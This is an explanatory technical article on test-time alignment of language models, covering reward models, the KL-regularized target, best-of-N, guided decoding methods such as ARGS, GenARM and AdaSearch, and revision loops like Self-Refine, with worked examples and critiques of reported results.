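# Test-time alignment of language models by planning and iterative refinement

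## Changing a model's answers without changing its weights

Test-time alignment methods make a language model's answers fit a stated preference during generation, without changing the model's weights. Fine-tuning, the more familiar approach, adjusts the weights in advance for all later prompts. Test-time methods instead use extra computation for each answer. Some generate several candidates and keep the best, some look ahead at possible continuations before choosing a sentence, and some revise a finished draft using a score or criticism. Many papers use the term "inference-time alignment", since running a trained model is usually called inference.

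This approach is attractive mainly because preferences differ between users and change over time, retraining a large model is expensive, and the owners of many strong models keep the weights private. But each answer takes more computation, and its quality depends on whatever supplies the score that guides it.

### Preferences, reward models and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. To write, a program draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product with one factor per token:

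$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) = \prod_i \pi_{\text{base}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the $i$-th, and the subscript marks the base model, which writes the text and whose weights stay frozen. Two runs on the same prompt usually produce different answers, which makes it possible to choose between them.

Predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their paper describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's fine-tuned version of GPT-3. A team of about 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI used comparisons like these to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt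 and an answer and returns a single number.

Getting from comparisons to a number takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

When one answer scores a point higher than another, a person picks it about 73% of the time, and with a two-point lead, 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states this as two lemmas. Scores for different prompts are therefore not strictly comparable,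 which is easy to forget when a method applies one fixed threshold to all its scores.

The preference data is also noisy. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of the labelers, the models predicted those labelers' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the remaining fifth's with 69.6%. The score reflects the preferences of a few dozen people following written instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure human values in general.

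Fine-tuning changes a model's weights to fit human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train the model on example answers from human writers, then fit a reward model that scores answers. Finally, they have the model generate answers and adjust its weights to make high-scoring ones more probable, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, needs neither a separate reward model nor newly generated answers. It uses recorded pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. The effect of fine-tuning can be large. Labelers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

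### The target that the methods share

Chasing the highest score and nothing else would be a mistake. A reward model is accurate mainly on the kind of answer it saw in training, and a writer that always returned its single top-scoring answer would lose all variety. Researchers therefore usually start from a compromise. They look for the distribution $\pi$ over answers that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

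The first term is the average reward. The KL divergence in the second term measures how far $\pi$ is from the base model. It is the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x))$ over answers drawn from $\pi$, so it is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as $\pi$ puts more probability on answers that the base model rarely writes. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily this distance counts against the reward. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) treats RLHF, DPO and test-time methods such as controlled decoding as attempts to solve this same problem.

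It has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The solution multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then divides by the sum of these products, $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a compact proof. Taking logarithms of the solution expresses the reward as $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{base}}) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels the base-model terms and leaves $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is at most zero, with equality only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

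*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula as an application of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A posterior cannot give weight to anything the prior rules out, so if the base model would never write a good answer to some prompt, the target distribution gives good answers zero probability for any choice of $\beta$.

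Suppose a model can answer a prompt with only three drafts, A, B and C, which have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. At $\beta = 1$ the weights are $0.6 \times e^0 = 0.600$, $0.3 \times e^1 = 0.815$ and $0.1 \times e^2 = 0.739$. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.154, gives the target's probabilities.

| | Reward | Base model | Target, β = 1 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
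| Draft A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Draft B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Draft C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Average reward | | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.21 |
| KL from the base model | | 0 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Average reward minus KL | | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

Draft A goes from the most common answer to the least common. Draft C's share more than triples but stays below B's, because the base model rarely writes C. Halving $\beta$ to 0.5 would give C about 66%, while raising it to 5 would keep all three drafts close to their original shares. Always returning C would earn the full reward of 2 with a KL penalty of $\log 10$, or 2.30, for a total of −0.30, which is worse than leaving the base model unchanged.

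The last column shows best-of-N, the simplest test-time method, which generates N independent answers, scores each and keeps the highest-scoring one. With four draws, it returns A only if all four are A, which has probability $0.6^4 = 0.13$. It returns C if at least one draw is C, which has probability $1 - 0.9^4 = 0.34$, and it returns B otherwise. Best-of-4 earns more reward than the target but moves further from the base model, so it does slightly worse on the trade-off between the two at $\beta = 1$.

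No other value of $\beta$ reproduces that column either. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. If C scored 200 instead of 2, its share under best-of-4 would stay at 34%, while the target would return C almost every time. However, *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) shows that under strong assumptions about how scores are distributed, best-of-N approximates the target for a $\beta$ that shrinks as N grows. More computation therefore makes best-of-N favor high scores more strongly instead of bringing it closer to a fixed compromise. C's share rises from 34% with 4 draws to 81% with 16.

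Best-of-N has no access to the true reward, so it selects answers using scores from a reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that when these scores are inaccurate, best-of-N gets worse once N is large enough, a failure called over-optimisation.

The distance that best-of-N travels has a history of its own. Papers long reported its KL divergence as exactly $\log N - (N-1)/N$. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound. For the three drafts it gives 0.64 where the true figure is 0.52, and for a model with two equally likely answers the true figure never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. For long texts the formula does better, since the model hardly ever writes the same page twice. The same paper also bounds how often the best of N answers can outscore a single fresh one, at $N/(N+1)$.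 That is 80% with four draws and 94% with sixteen, so most of the available gain comes early. (The reward model is the judge in these comparisons, so the bound concerns scores and not what a reader would think.)

Nobody can compute the target exactly for real text, because $Z$ is a sum over all possible texts, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ texts of a hundred tokens. Every method therefore approximates the target. Fine-tuning learns one approximation for all prompts, and Faria and Smith argue that it must give up quality on individual prompts to do well on average. A test-time method works only on the prompt at hand, but it repeats its extra computation for every answer, while a fine-tuned model answers in a single pass.

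### Writing as a sequence of decisions

Researchers use the Markov decision process from reinforcement learning to describe where a method intervenes during text generation. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, a rule for what state comes next, and a reward. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives a simple version for text. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the current text with that token appended. The reward is zero until the end token, when the finished answer receives its score.

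Text is unusually convenient to plan over because the next state is certain. Appending a word has exactly one result, whereas a robot's planner has to predict how the world will respond to a push. A program can therefore copy an unfinished text, try ten continuations and discard nine, which takes only computation. It is still uncertain how the base model would continue from there and how the reward model would score the result.

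How much text counts as one action is a design choice. *CPGD* (2025) describes the two usual options, a single token or the whole response. *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind TMPC, also allows anything in between, such as a phrase, a sentence or a paragraph. If each token is an action, a thousand-token answer takes a thousand decisions but gets only one score at the end, so it is unclear which tokens contributed to the score. Treating the whole answer as one action means choosing among an astronomical number of possible texts. Wang and colleagues call these difficulties the curse of horizon and the curse of dimensionality. In RLHF, the reward model learns from whole answers while the training algorithm optimises token by token, which Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) call an interesting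 contradiction in *From r to Q*.

Here, planning means choosing the next piece of text based on a prediction of what will come later, and revising means changing a text that is already complete.

In this version of the three-draft example, A and C open with the same sentence and B opens with a different one. A planner choosing the first sentence has no finished text to score. It can generate rollouts, which are continuations used only for scoring, or use a value function, which estimates the final score expected if the base model continues from a given partial text. After the shared opening, the base model writes A, which scores 0, six times out of seven and C, which scores 2, the rest of the time, so the expected score is 2/7, or about 0.29. After B's opening, the expected score is 1. A planner that compares average scores therefore picks B's opening and can no longer reach C, the best draft.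 A planner that generates ten rollouts from each opening and compares the best scores has a 79% chance of seeing C, in which case it picks the shared opening. The choice therefore depends on whether the planner predicts the average score or the best one. A reviser starts with a complete draft, in this case A, and can keep the opening and replace the rest.

Iterative refinement, where the model repeatedly rewrites a complete draft using feedback on earlier ones, also changes the prompt. The old draft or the feedback is added to it, so the next draft comes from a different distribution, whereas best-of-N samples every answer from the same prompt. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe their procedure, *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (TPO), as a search for a better context with the parameters held fixed.

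Revising does not have to involve written feedback, however. QAlign, the method of Faria and Smith, cuts a complete draft at a random point, lets the base model write a new ending, and compares the scores. It accepts the new draft with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; e^{(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})/\beta} \cdot \frac{\text{length of old}}{\text{length of new}}\right\}$$

If the lengths are equal, a higher-scoring draft always replaces the old one, and at $\beta = 1$ a draft that scores one point lower replaces it 37% of the time. The procedure accepts some worse drafts so that, over a long enough run, the drafts it passes through follow the distribution $\pi^*$. TPO has no such guarantee and returns the highest-scoring draft it has found.

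### What "frozen" permits

"Without fine-tuning" describes only the model that generates the text. Alignment methods that leave this model unchanged often add a second component with its own trained weights. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) divides alignment methods into "generator improvement" and "inference-time add-on". Its own method, controlled decoding, is an add-on that steers a frozen model with a value function called a prefix scorer. In the experiments, the frozen model was PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, and the prefix scorer was a fine-tuned copy of the same model.

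*SDA* (2025) sorts inference-time methods into those that add outside components and those that use the model's own abilities, as in self-refinement, where the base model supplies its own feedback. RAIN, a tree-search method, also has the base model evaluate its own text and uses no reward model.

Methods differ just as widely in how much access they need to the base model. Huang and colleagues' formal definition allows an algorithm to sample answers, obtain their scores and read their log-probabilities. Not every method uses all of this access, and at least one needs more.

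| Method | Trained component besides the base model | Access to the base model while writing |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Reward model | Complete answers |
| Controlled decoding, token by token | Value function | Probabilities of the next token |
| Controlled decoding, block by block | Value function | Continuations of a partial text |
| RE-Control | Value function on the model's hidden states | Internal activations, which the method alters |
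| QAlign | Reward model | Continuations of a partial text |
| TPO | Reward model | Answers to prompts |

The last column shows which methods can be used on a model whose weights are private. Best-of-N and TPO need only ordinary access to the model. QAlign could run through a commercial interface that accepts the beginning of an answer and continues it, though Faria and Smith tested it only on models with open weights. RE-Control cannot be used unless the owner gives access to the network's internals.

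A model described as "frozen" may or may not have been aligned by earlier training. Li and colleagues applied TPO both to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had never had preference training and to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which had. Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been tuned to follow instructions. An improvement on an already tuned model adds to its earlier alignment, which is a different result from raising an untuned model to the same level.

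The methods are all recent. Yang and Klein published FUDGE, an early method for scoring partial texts, in 2021. Madaan and colleagues published Self-Refine in 2023, and controlled decoding came out that October. ARGS, by Khanov and colleagues, followed in 2024, and TPO in January 2025. TMPC came out in 2025 as Plan2Align and appeared under its current name at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

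## Guiding the text while it is being written

Guided decoding uses a score to influence which token or block of text comes next, so it must score unfinished text. But most reward models are trained only on finished answers. The methods below differ mainly in how they address this mismatch and in how much text they generate before each decision.

### ARGS: a reward for every token

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, proposed a very simple rule. At each step the program takes the $k$ likeliest next tokens, appends each in turn to the text so far and runs the reward model on the results. It then keeps the token $v$ with the highest total:

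$$\log \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<i}) + w \cdot r(x, y_{<i}, v)$$

The weight $w$ sets how much the reward counts. At $w = 0$ the rule becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token.

Khanov and colleagues tested the rule on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which crowd workers marked the more helpful and harmless of two replies. The base model was a LLaMA-7B that they had fine-tuned on the preferred replies. With $w = 1.5$, $k = 10$ and replies of up to 128 tokens, the average reward was 19.56% higher than with greedy decoding. That figure is hard to interpret because the same reward model both steered and scored the text, and because percentage changes in its score depend on an arbitrary zero point.

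GPT-4 also compared replies to 300 prompts. ARGS won or tied 64.33% of the time against greedy decoding, but only 54.33% and 55.33% against two standard random sampling methods. Two equally good methods would both score above 50% when ties count as wins, so the last two results are weak evidence that ARGS improves on random sampling.

Khanov and colleagues found that as they increased $w$, the weight on the reward, the average reward rose and then fell. They suspected that it fell because a large $w$ favors short-term rewards.

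### Why the score of an opening can mislead

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, proved that a reward model trained on complete answers may assign any value to a partial one, because the training loss compares only finished answers. In their extreme case, the model returns zero for every unfinished text and the correct reward at the last token. This model fits the preference data perfectly but would give ARGS no guidance until the answer was complete.

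In an invented example, a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet, and the base model can open with "Certainly!" or "Blot". With either opening, the finished answer is either a full set of instructions, with a reward of 2, or a vague paragraph, with a reward of 0.

| | "Certainly!" | "Blot" |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's probability | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Reward model's score for the opening alone | 0.9 | 0.2 |
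| Chance that full instructions follow | 30% | 80% |
| Expected final reward | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| ARGS total at $w = 1$ | 0.39 | −0.72 |
| Same total, using the expected final reward | 0.09 | 0.68 |

ARGS picks the polite opening because it looks like the start of a good reply, but that opening usually leads to a poor one. Scoring each opening by its expected final reward, rather than on its own, selects the other opening.

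The theorem allows prefix scores to be arbitrary, but in practice they aren't. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb et al., 2025) scored replies to 50 HH-RLHF prompts in blocks and compared the partial scores with the final ones. The correlation was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. The 0.97 is unsurprising if these replies had the paper's usual four blocks, since three-quarters of the text was already written by then. The 0.51 is more useful, but it is only moderate, and it may overstate how well the method works. If some prompts get high scores throughout, the correlation across prompts will be high even when the scoring model is bad at ranking two openings for the same prompt.

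Newer tests of ARGS are also consistent with a weak but real signal. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, ran it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a much stronger reward model. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, rose from 44.1% to 51.4%. On HH-RLHF, the average score from a Gemini judge rose only from 8.03 to 8.12, while best-of-64 reached 8.67. With a 3-billion-parameter model and a weaker reward model, ARGS lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy from 39.5% to 37.3%. ARGS was also slow, taking 212 minutes for 100 HH-RLHF prompts, slightly longer than writing 64 complete answers to each.

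### What a partial text is worth

The expected final reward in the carpet example is a value function:

$$V(x, y_{\le i}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{endings} \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\, r(x, y) \,\big]$$

This average is not quite what the target distribution $\pi^*$ requires, however. Summing $\pi^*$ over every ending that follows a token $v$ gives the exact rule for choosing that token:

$$\pi^*(v \mid x, y_{<i}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<i}) \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \mid y_{<i}, v \,\big]$$

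The right score for a prefix is therefore $\beta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$, added to the log-probability with weight $w = 1/\beta$. This score is close to the average reward when $\beta$ is large and approaches the reward of the best ending as $\beta$ shrinks. At $\beta = 1$ the two openings score 1.07 and 1.81, and the target opens with "Blot" 58% of the time, up from the base model's 40%.

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) is at one end of this range, giving each prefix the score of its best possible completion. Since no reward arrives before the end, a prefix's score must equal that of its best one-token extension. The method trains a reward model by alternating between the usual Bradley–Terry loss on complete answers and a second loss that enforces this equality on prefixes of the preferred answers. However, the score is a poor guide if the base model rarely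 writes the best completion. In the carpet example, both openings would score 2 because full instructions can follow either, so the base probabilities would tip the choice toward "Certainly!".

The most direct way to estimate the value is to generate complete rollouts from each candidate and average their rewards. The reward model then scores only finished answers, as it did in training, so Rashid and colleagues' objection no longer applies. Choosing every token this way takes an enormous amount of computation. For a 500-token answer with ten candidates per token and eight rollouts per candidate, the base model generates 40,000 endings of about 250 tokens on average, or ten million tokens. Deciding once every 32 tokens reduces this to roughly 330,000 tokens.

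### Learning the value in advance

A trained network can replace rollouts during generation. Controlled decoding generates rollouts in advance and trains its prefix scorer to predict their rewards from the partial text. RE-Control trains its value function on the base model's hidden states, the internal vectors the model computes as it reads a text. At each step, it shifts the current hidden state in the direction that raises the predicted value and generates the next token from the altered state, so it needs no list of candidate tokens.

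Rashid and colleagues train directly on prefixes, cutting both answers of a preference pair to the same length and giving each piece the label of the answer it came from. With unlimited data, the score difference between two prefixes gives the probability that the first one's completed answer beats the second one's. They report better results than ARGS and controlled decoding on three text-generation datasets, and results similar to those of fine-tuning. One weakness is that the probability refers to the endings in the preference data, which the base model might never write. Another, which Rashid and colleagues prove, is that the resulting rule for each token is a ratio of two different RLHF policies, one for each prefix length, so it doesn't match the target for complete answers.

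An autoregressive reward model has the same form as a language model. It reads the partial text once and returns a number for every token in the vocabulary, where ARGS needs a separate evaluation for each candidate. GenARM, introduced by Xu and colleagues in 2025, defines the reward of an answer as the sum of these numbers:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training uses ordinary preferences between complete answers. The arbitrariness that Rashid and colleagues identified goes away, because the probabilities $\pi_\theta$ must add up to one at every step and the model can't postpone its whole verdict to the last token. To write, the program multiplies the two distributions and draws from the product:

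$$\tilde\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \cdot \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\beta}$$

Rescaling the product at every token discards information about how promising the remaining endings are, so the text as a whole still follows the corresponding target only approximately.

GenARM can also combine several preferences, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, by multiplying in one reward model for each and using the user's weights as exponents. That means running all of them for every token. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, use a single model instead. They blend the embeddings of short descriptions of the preferences according to the user's weights, and from the blend they compute two vectors, $\gamma$ and $\eta$, that rescale and shift the reward model's internal features $h'$:

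$$\tilde h = (1 + \gamma) \odot h' + \eta$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The main test used Alpaca-7B and 1,500 questions from a safety dataset, with eleven settings of the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Methods were compared by hypervolume, the area of the helpfulness–harmlessness plane that a method's eleven results cover. UniARM reached 129.2, compared with 109.0 for PARM, an earlier single-model method, and 97.7 for GenARM.

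A small reward model can also guide a much larger language model. With the 7-billion-parameter reward models guiding a frozen Alpaca-65B, the hypervolumes were 131.8, 120.9 and 111.7. In a further test with three preferences, UniARM took 8.7 seconds to generate 128 tokens, while GenARM took 18.6. However, Xie and colleagues used off-the-shelf reward models both to label the training pairs and to score the results. The hypervolumes therefore measure how well UniARM reproduces those models' preferences, and no person or independent judge scored the results.

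### Choosing whole blocks

Larger blocks mean fewer decisions, with more text to score at each one. Blockwise best-of-N generates several versions of the next block, keeps the one that gives the text so far the highest score, and repeats from there. Quamar and colleagues' AdaSearch changes only how many versions each block gets. For a 128-token reply split into four 32-token blocks, its main schedule, "decay", generates 64 versions of the first block, then 32, 16 and 8 of the next three. These 120 blocks contain as many tokens as 30 complete replies, so the fair comparison is with best-of-30.

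The variance of the reward across sampled blocks fell by nearly 46% from the first block to the second, and by more than 75% by the fourth. This favors using more compute early, because choosing among candidates gains more when they differ more. However, the partial score is also least reliable in the first block, where its correlation with the final reward was 0.51.

Quamar and colleagues ran eight models on four tasks, with 300 prompts each, and had GPT-4.1 compare every method's answers with plain samples from the same model. In the abstract, they claim win-rate improvements of over 10% relative to best-of-N. In the detailed results, AdaSearch leads by more than ten points in seven of 32 comparisons and loses one. Its largest lead is with Mistral-7B on grade-school mathematics (77.2% against 53.7%).

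Most of the gain over best-of-30 on HH-RLHF comes from choosing block by block. The eight models average 70.5% with best-of-30, 75.4% with equal sampling of every block, and 76.9% with the decay schedules. The preference for early blocks therefore adds about 1.5 percentage points, which is small for tests of 300 prompts. The HH-RLHF judge was also told to compare replies solely on harmlessness. A first sentence that declines the request does very well by that standard, which may explain why early blocks matter so much here, and why 7- and 8-billion-parameter models with AdaSearch beat a 405-billion-parameter Llama in 70% to 85% of comparisons.

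Tree search keeps several versions of each block, whereas blockwise search commits to one and can't return to the others. In the blockwise form of tree search, the program holds $k$ partial texts, extends each in $k$ ways, scores all $k^2$ results and keeps the best $k$. Quamar and colleagues treat this as a version of TreeBoN, a 2024 method that combines best-of-N with a search tree and prunes weak branches during generation. Keeping more branches for the early blocks raised its win rate on HH-RLHF by 1.7 to 5.4 points for the four models they tried. In RAIN, the base model evaluates its own text and the program rewinds to try another branch when the evaluation is poor, so the search depends on the model's ability to recognize faults in unfinished text.

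### Searching for the best ending

If the program is going to write a hundred endings and keep one, the average ending hardly matters. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, define the value of a partial text $s$ as the expected best reward among $N$ endings:

$$V_N(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(R_1, \dots, R_N)\big]$$

Measuring this directly for every opening would use up the budget, so Li and colleagues estimate it from a small sample. They assume that the upper tail of the rewards, though not the rest, follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Then $V_N = \mu + \sigma E(N)$, where $E(N)$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.0 for four draws and 2.5 for a hundred.

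When only the best of several endings is kept, the spread of an opening's rewards can matter more than their mean. Suppose one opening leads to rewards with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.5, and another to rewards with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.0. With one ending each, the first opening is better. The two are about level at four endings, and at a hundred the second has an expected best reward of 3.0, against 2.25 for the first.

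The search itself has two rounds:

1. Generate $K$ openings of 100 tokens and write $m$ complete endings for each.
2. Fit the tail of each opening's rewards, predict $V_N$, spend the rest of the budget on the opening with the highest prediction, and return the best answer found in either round.

With a budget of 1,000 answers, the published formulas give about 66 endings for each of seven or eight openings, which takes half the budget. The fit uses only the top tenth of the scores, so each prediction is based on six or seven scores.

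Li and colleagues prove, for a simplified case in which all rewards are normally distributed, that their search with $N$ answers does at least as well as best-of-N with $N^{1+\gamma}$ answers when the budget is large enough. The value of $\gamma$ depends on how the spread of rewards within openings compares with the spread between them, and is largest, at $1/8$, when the two are equal. At that value, their search with 1,000 answers would do at least as well as best-of-N with about 2,400.

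The experiments used competition mathematics. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 1,000 answers per problem, the method's best rewards on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school competition, added up to 120.2, against 92.9 for best-of-N. At 500 answers, choosing the opening by its predicted tail gave 91.2 and choosing it by its mean gave 61.5, which supports the central idea. But the evidence has two serious gaps. The paper reports the reward model's scores and never the number of problems solved, although the answers are known, so the extra reward may include the reward model's mistakes. The paper also says the method matches best-of-N at half the budget, but the scores it gives for this contradict its main result. Best-of-1,000 with the 7-billion-parameter model gets 247.1 in one paragraph and 337.9 in the next.

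### Updating the value as the text changes

A value function trained on the base model's rollouts predicts how well the base model would finish a text without guidance. Its estimate for a weak opening is therefore too low if guidance can lead to a better ending.

In reinforcement learning, policy iteration alternates between estimating the value of the current way of acting and improving on it. The method of successive policy iterations applies this to a frozen model, storing what it learns in value functions. It samples answers, uses the current value function to favor the better ones, trains a new value function on the result, and repeats. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers with those of a strong reference model, the method raised the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 30.71% to 43.80%. Each round needs new samples and more training, so the computation required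 before the first user's prompt starts to approach that of fine-tuning.

### Following the reward model's gradient

Every search so far waits for the base model to propose something good. Lin and Zhang instead use the reward model to propose a token. A reward model is a differentiable function of its input, so a single backward pass estimates how much the reward would change if any word in the vocabulary replaced a given token. Their method, GGRO, works as follows:

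1. The base model writes normally while the program tracks the entropy of its next-token distribution, $-\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.
2. When the entropy passes a threshold, the program uses the reward gradient to pick a "nudging token" and inserts it.
3. The base model continues to the next uncertain position. The program repeats the step with a new nudging token for the same stretch of text, up to a handful of times, and keeps the version with the highest reward.

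The printed formula for the nudging token has a minus sign that would favor tokens that lower the reward, but the surrounding text makes clear that Lin and Zhang intend the opposite. The swap works directly only when the reward model and the base model share a vocabulary, as the Llama pairs in the main tests do.

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GGRO narrowly led on both helpfulness and MMLU-Pro. It scored 8.75 for helpfulness on HH-RLHF, against 8.67 for best-of-64, and 54.0% on MMLU-Pro, against 53.2% for the best competing method. With the 3-billion-parameter model, simple rejection sampling was slightly more helpful than GGRO. GGRO's largest gain was in resistance to attacks that write the start of a harmful reply for the model.

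Lin and Zhang also removed the gradient and let the base model propose every candidate, which turns the method into best-of-N on segments. MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by only about one point, to 52.9%, compared with 44.1% for the unguided model. Most of the improvement in reasoning therefore comes from choosing among segments at uncertain points. Speed is the stronger argument for GGRO on such tasks. It finished 100 MMLU-Pro questions in 367 minutes, compared with 1,293 for best-of-64, because it intervenes at few positions in a long answer. On short conversational replies it was slower, at 252 minutes against 201.

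### Choosing a method

The choice of method usually depends first on how much access the user has to the model. Someone who can only send a partial text and receive a continuation can still use blockwise search, tree search with an outside reward model, or reward-tail search. With full access, training a value function or an autoregressive reward model makes sense when many prompts share the same preference, because the trained model can be reused for all of them. When the preference changes from one prompt to the next, searching over blocks with an existing reward model needs no preparation. In the table, "extra training" means training anything beyond the base model and an existing reward model.

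| Method | Unit of decision | Score needed | Extra training | Token probabilities | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | One token | Reward of the partial text | None | Yes | Attractive openings with poor endings |
| Complete rollouts | Token or block | Reward of finished answers | None | Only for single tokens | High cost, or noisy averages from few rollouts |
| Controlled decoding | Token or block | Value function | Value function | Only for single tokens | Estimates that ignore the effect of guidance |
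| RE-Control | One token | Value of the hidden state | Value function | Yes, plus activations | Unusable on models with private weights |
| GenARM, UniARM | One token | Autoregressive reward | Reward model of this form | Yes | Little account of the remaining endings |
| AdaSearch | Block of 32 or 64 tokens | Reward of the partial text | None | No | Early commitment on an unreliable score |
| TreeBoN, blockwise form | Block, several branches | Reward of the partial text | None | No | Pruning of slow starters |
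| RAIN | Short run of tokens | Base model's own evaluation | None | Yes | Faults that the base model cannot recognize |
| Reward-tail search | Opening of 100 tokens | Reward of finished answers | None | No | Tail estimates from a few scores |
| Successive policy iterations | Token or block | Series of value functions | One value function per round | Only for single tokens | Errors carried from round to round |
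| GGRO | Segment between uncertain points | Reward and its gradient | None | Yes | Incoherent tokens from a noisy gradient |

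## Revising complete drafts with scores and written criticism

Revision avoids the main difficulty of guided decoding because the reward model scores only complete drafts and any sentence can still be changed. But a score of −3.5 doesn't show which paragraph needs work, so most revision methods, with the exception of QAlign, have the base model criticise the draft in words.

### Self-Refine and the basic loop

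Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave the loop of draft, feedback and rewrite its standard form. One model does all the work, with a different prompt for each step:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. It writes feedback on the draft. Examples in the prompt show feedback that quotes the phrase at fault and proposes a specific change.
3. It rewrites the draft. The prompt for this step contains all earlier drafts and their feedback, to help the model avoid repeating a mistake.
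4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat up to four times, or until the feedback contains a signal to stop. The last draft is the answer.

In one example, the draft is a function that adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. The feedback is that the loop is slow and could be replaced with the formula $N(N+1)/2$, which the rewrite uses.

Madaan and colleagues tried the loop on seven tasks and reported an average improvement of about 20 percentage points. With GPT-4, the share of programs that the model sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. In a task that required 20 to 30 given words in one sentence, the score rose from 15 to 45. The average is hard to interpret because it mixes different kinds of numbers. In the dialogue task, the scores of the plain and refined answers add up to 100 for every model, so they must be shares of a head-to-head vote. The reported gain of 49.2 points for GPT-4 is therefore the difference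 between the refined answers' 74.6% of the vote and the plain answers' 25.4%.

On grade-school mathematics, Self-Refine raised GPT-4's accuracy only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the answers. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than 5%, so the models could fix some mistakes they had failed to notice. *ATLAS* (2026), a paper on allocating test-time computation, reports similar behavior in its Self-Refine baseline, which stopped after a single feedback call on most questions.

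Specific feedback helps more on some tasks than on others. When ChatGPT had to reverse the sentiment of a review, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. For speeding up programs, the corresponding scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failed cases from the program and mathematics tasks. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. In the other 6%, the feedback was good but the rewrite was bad.

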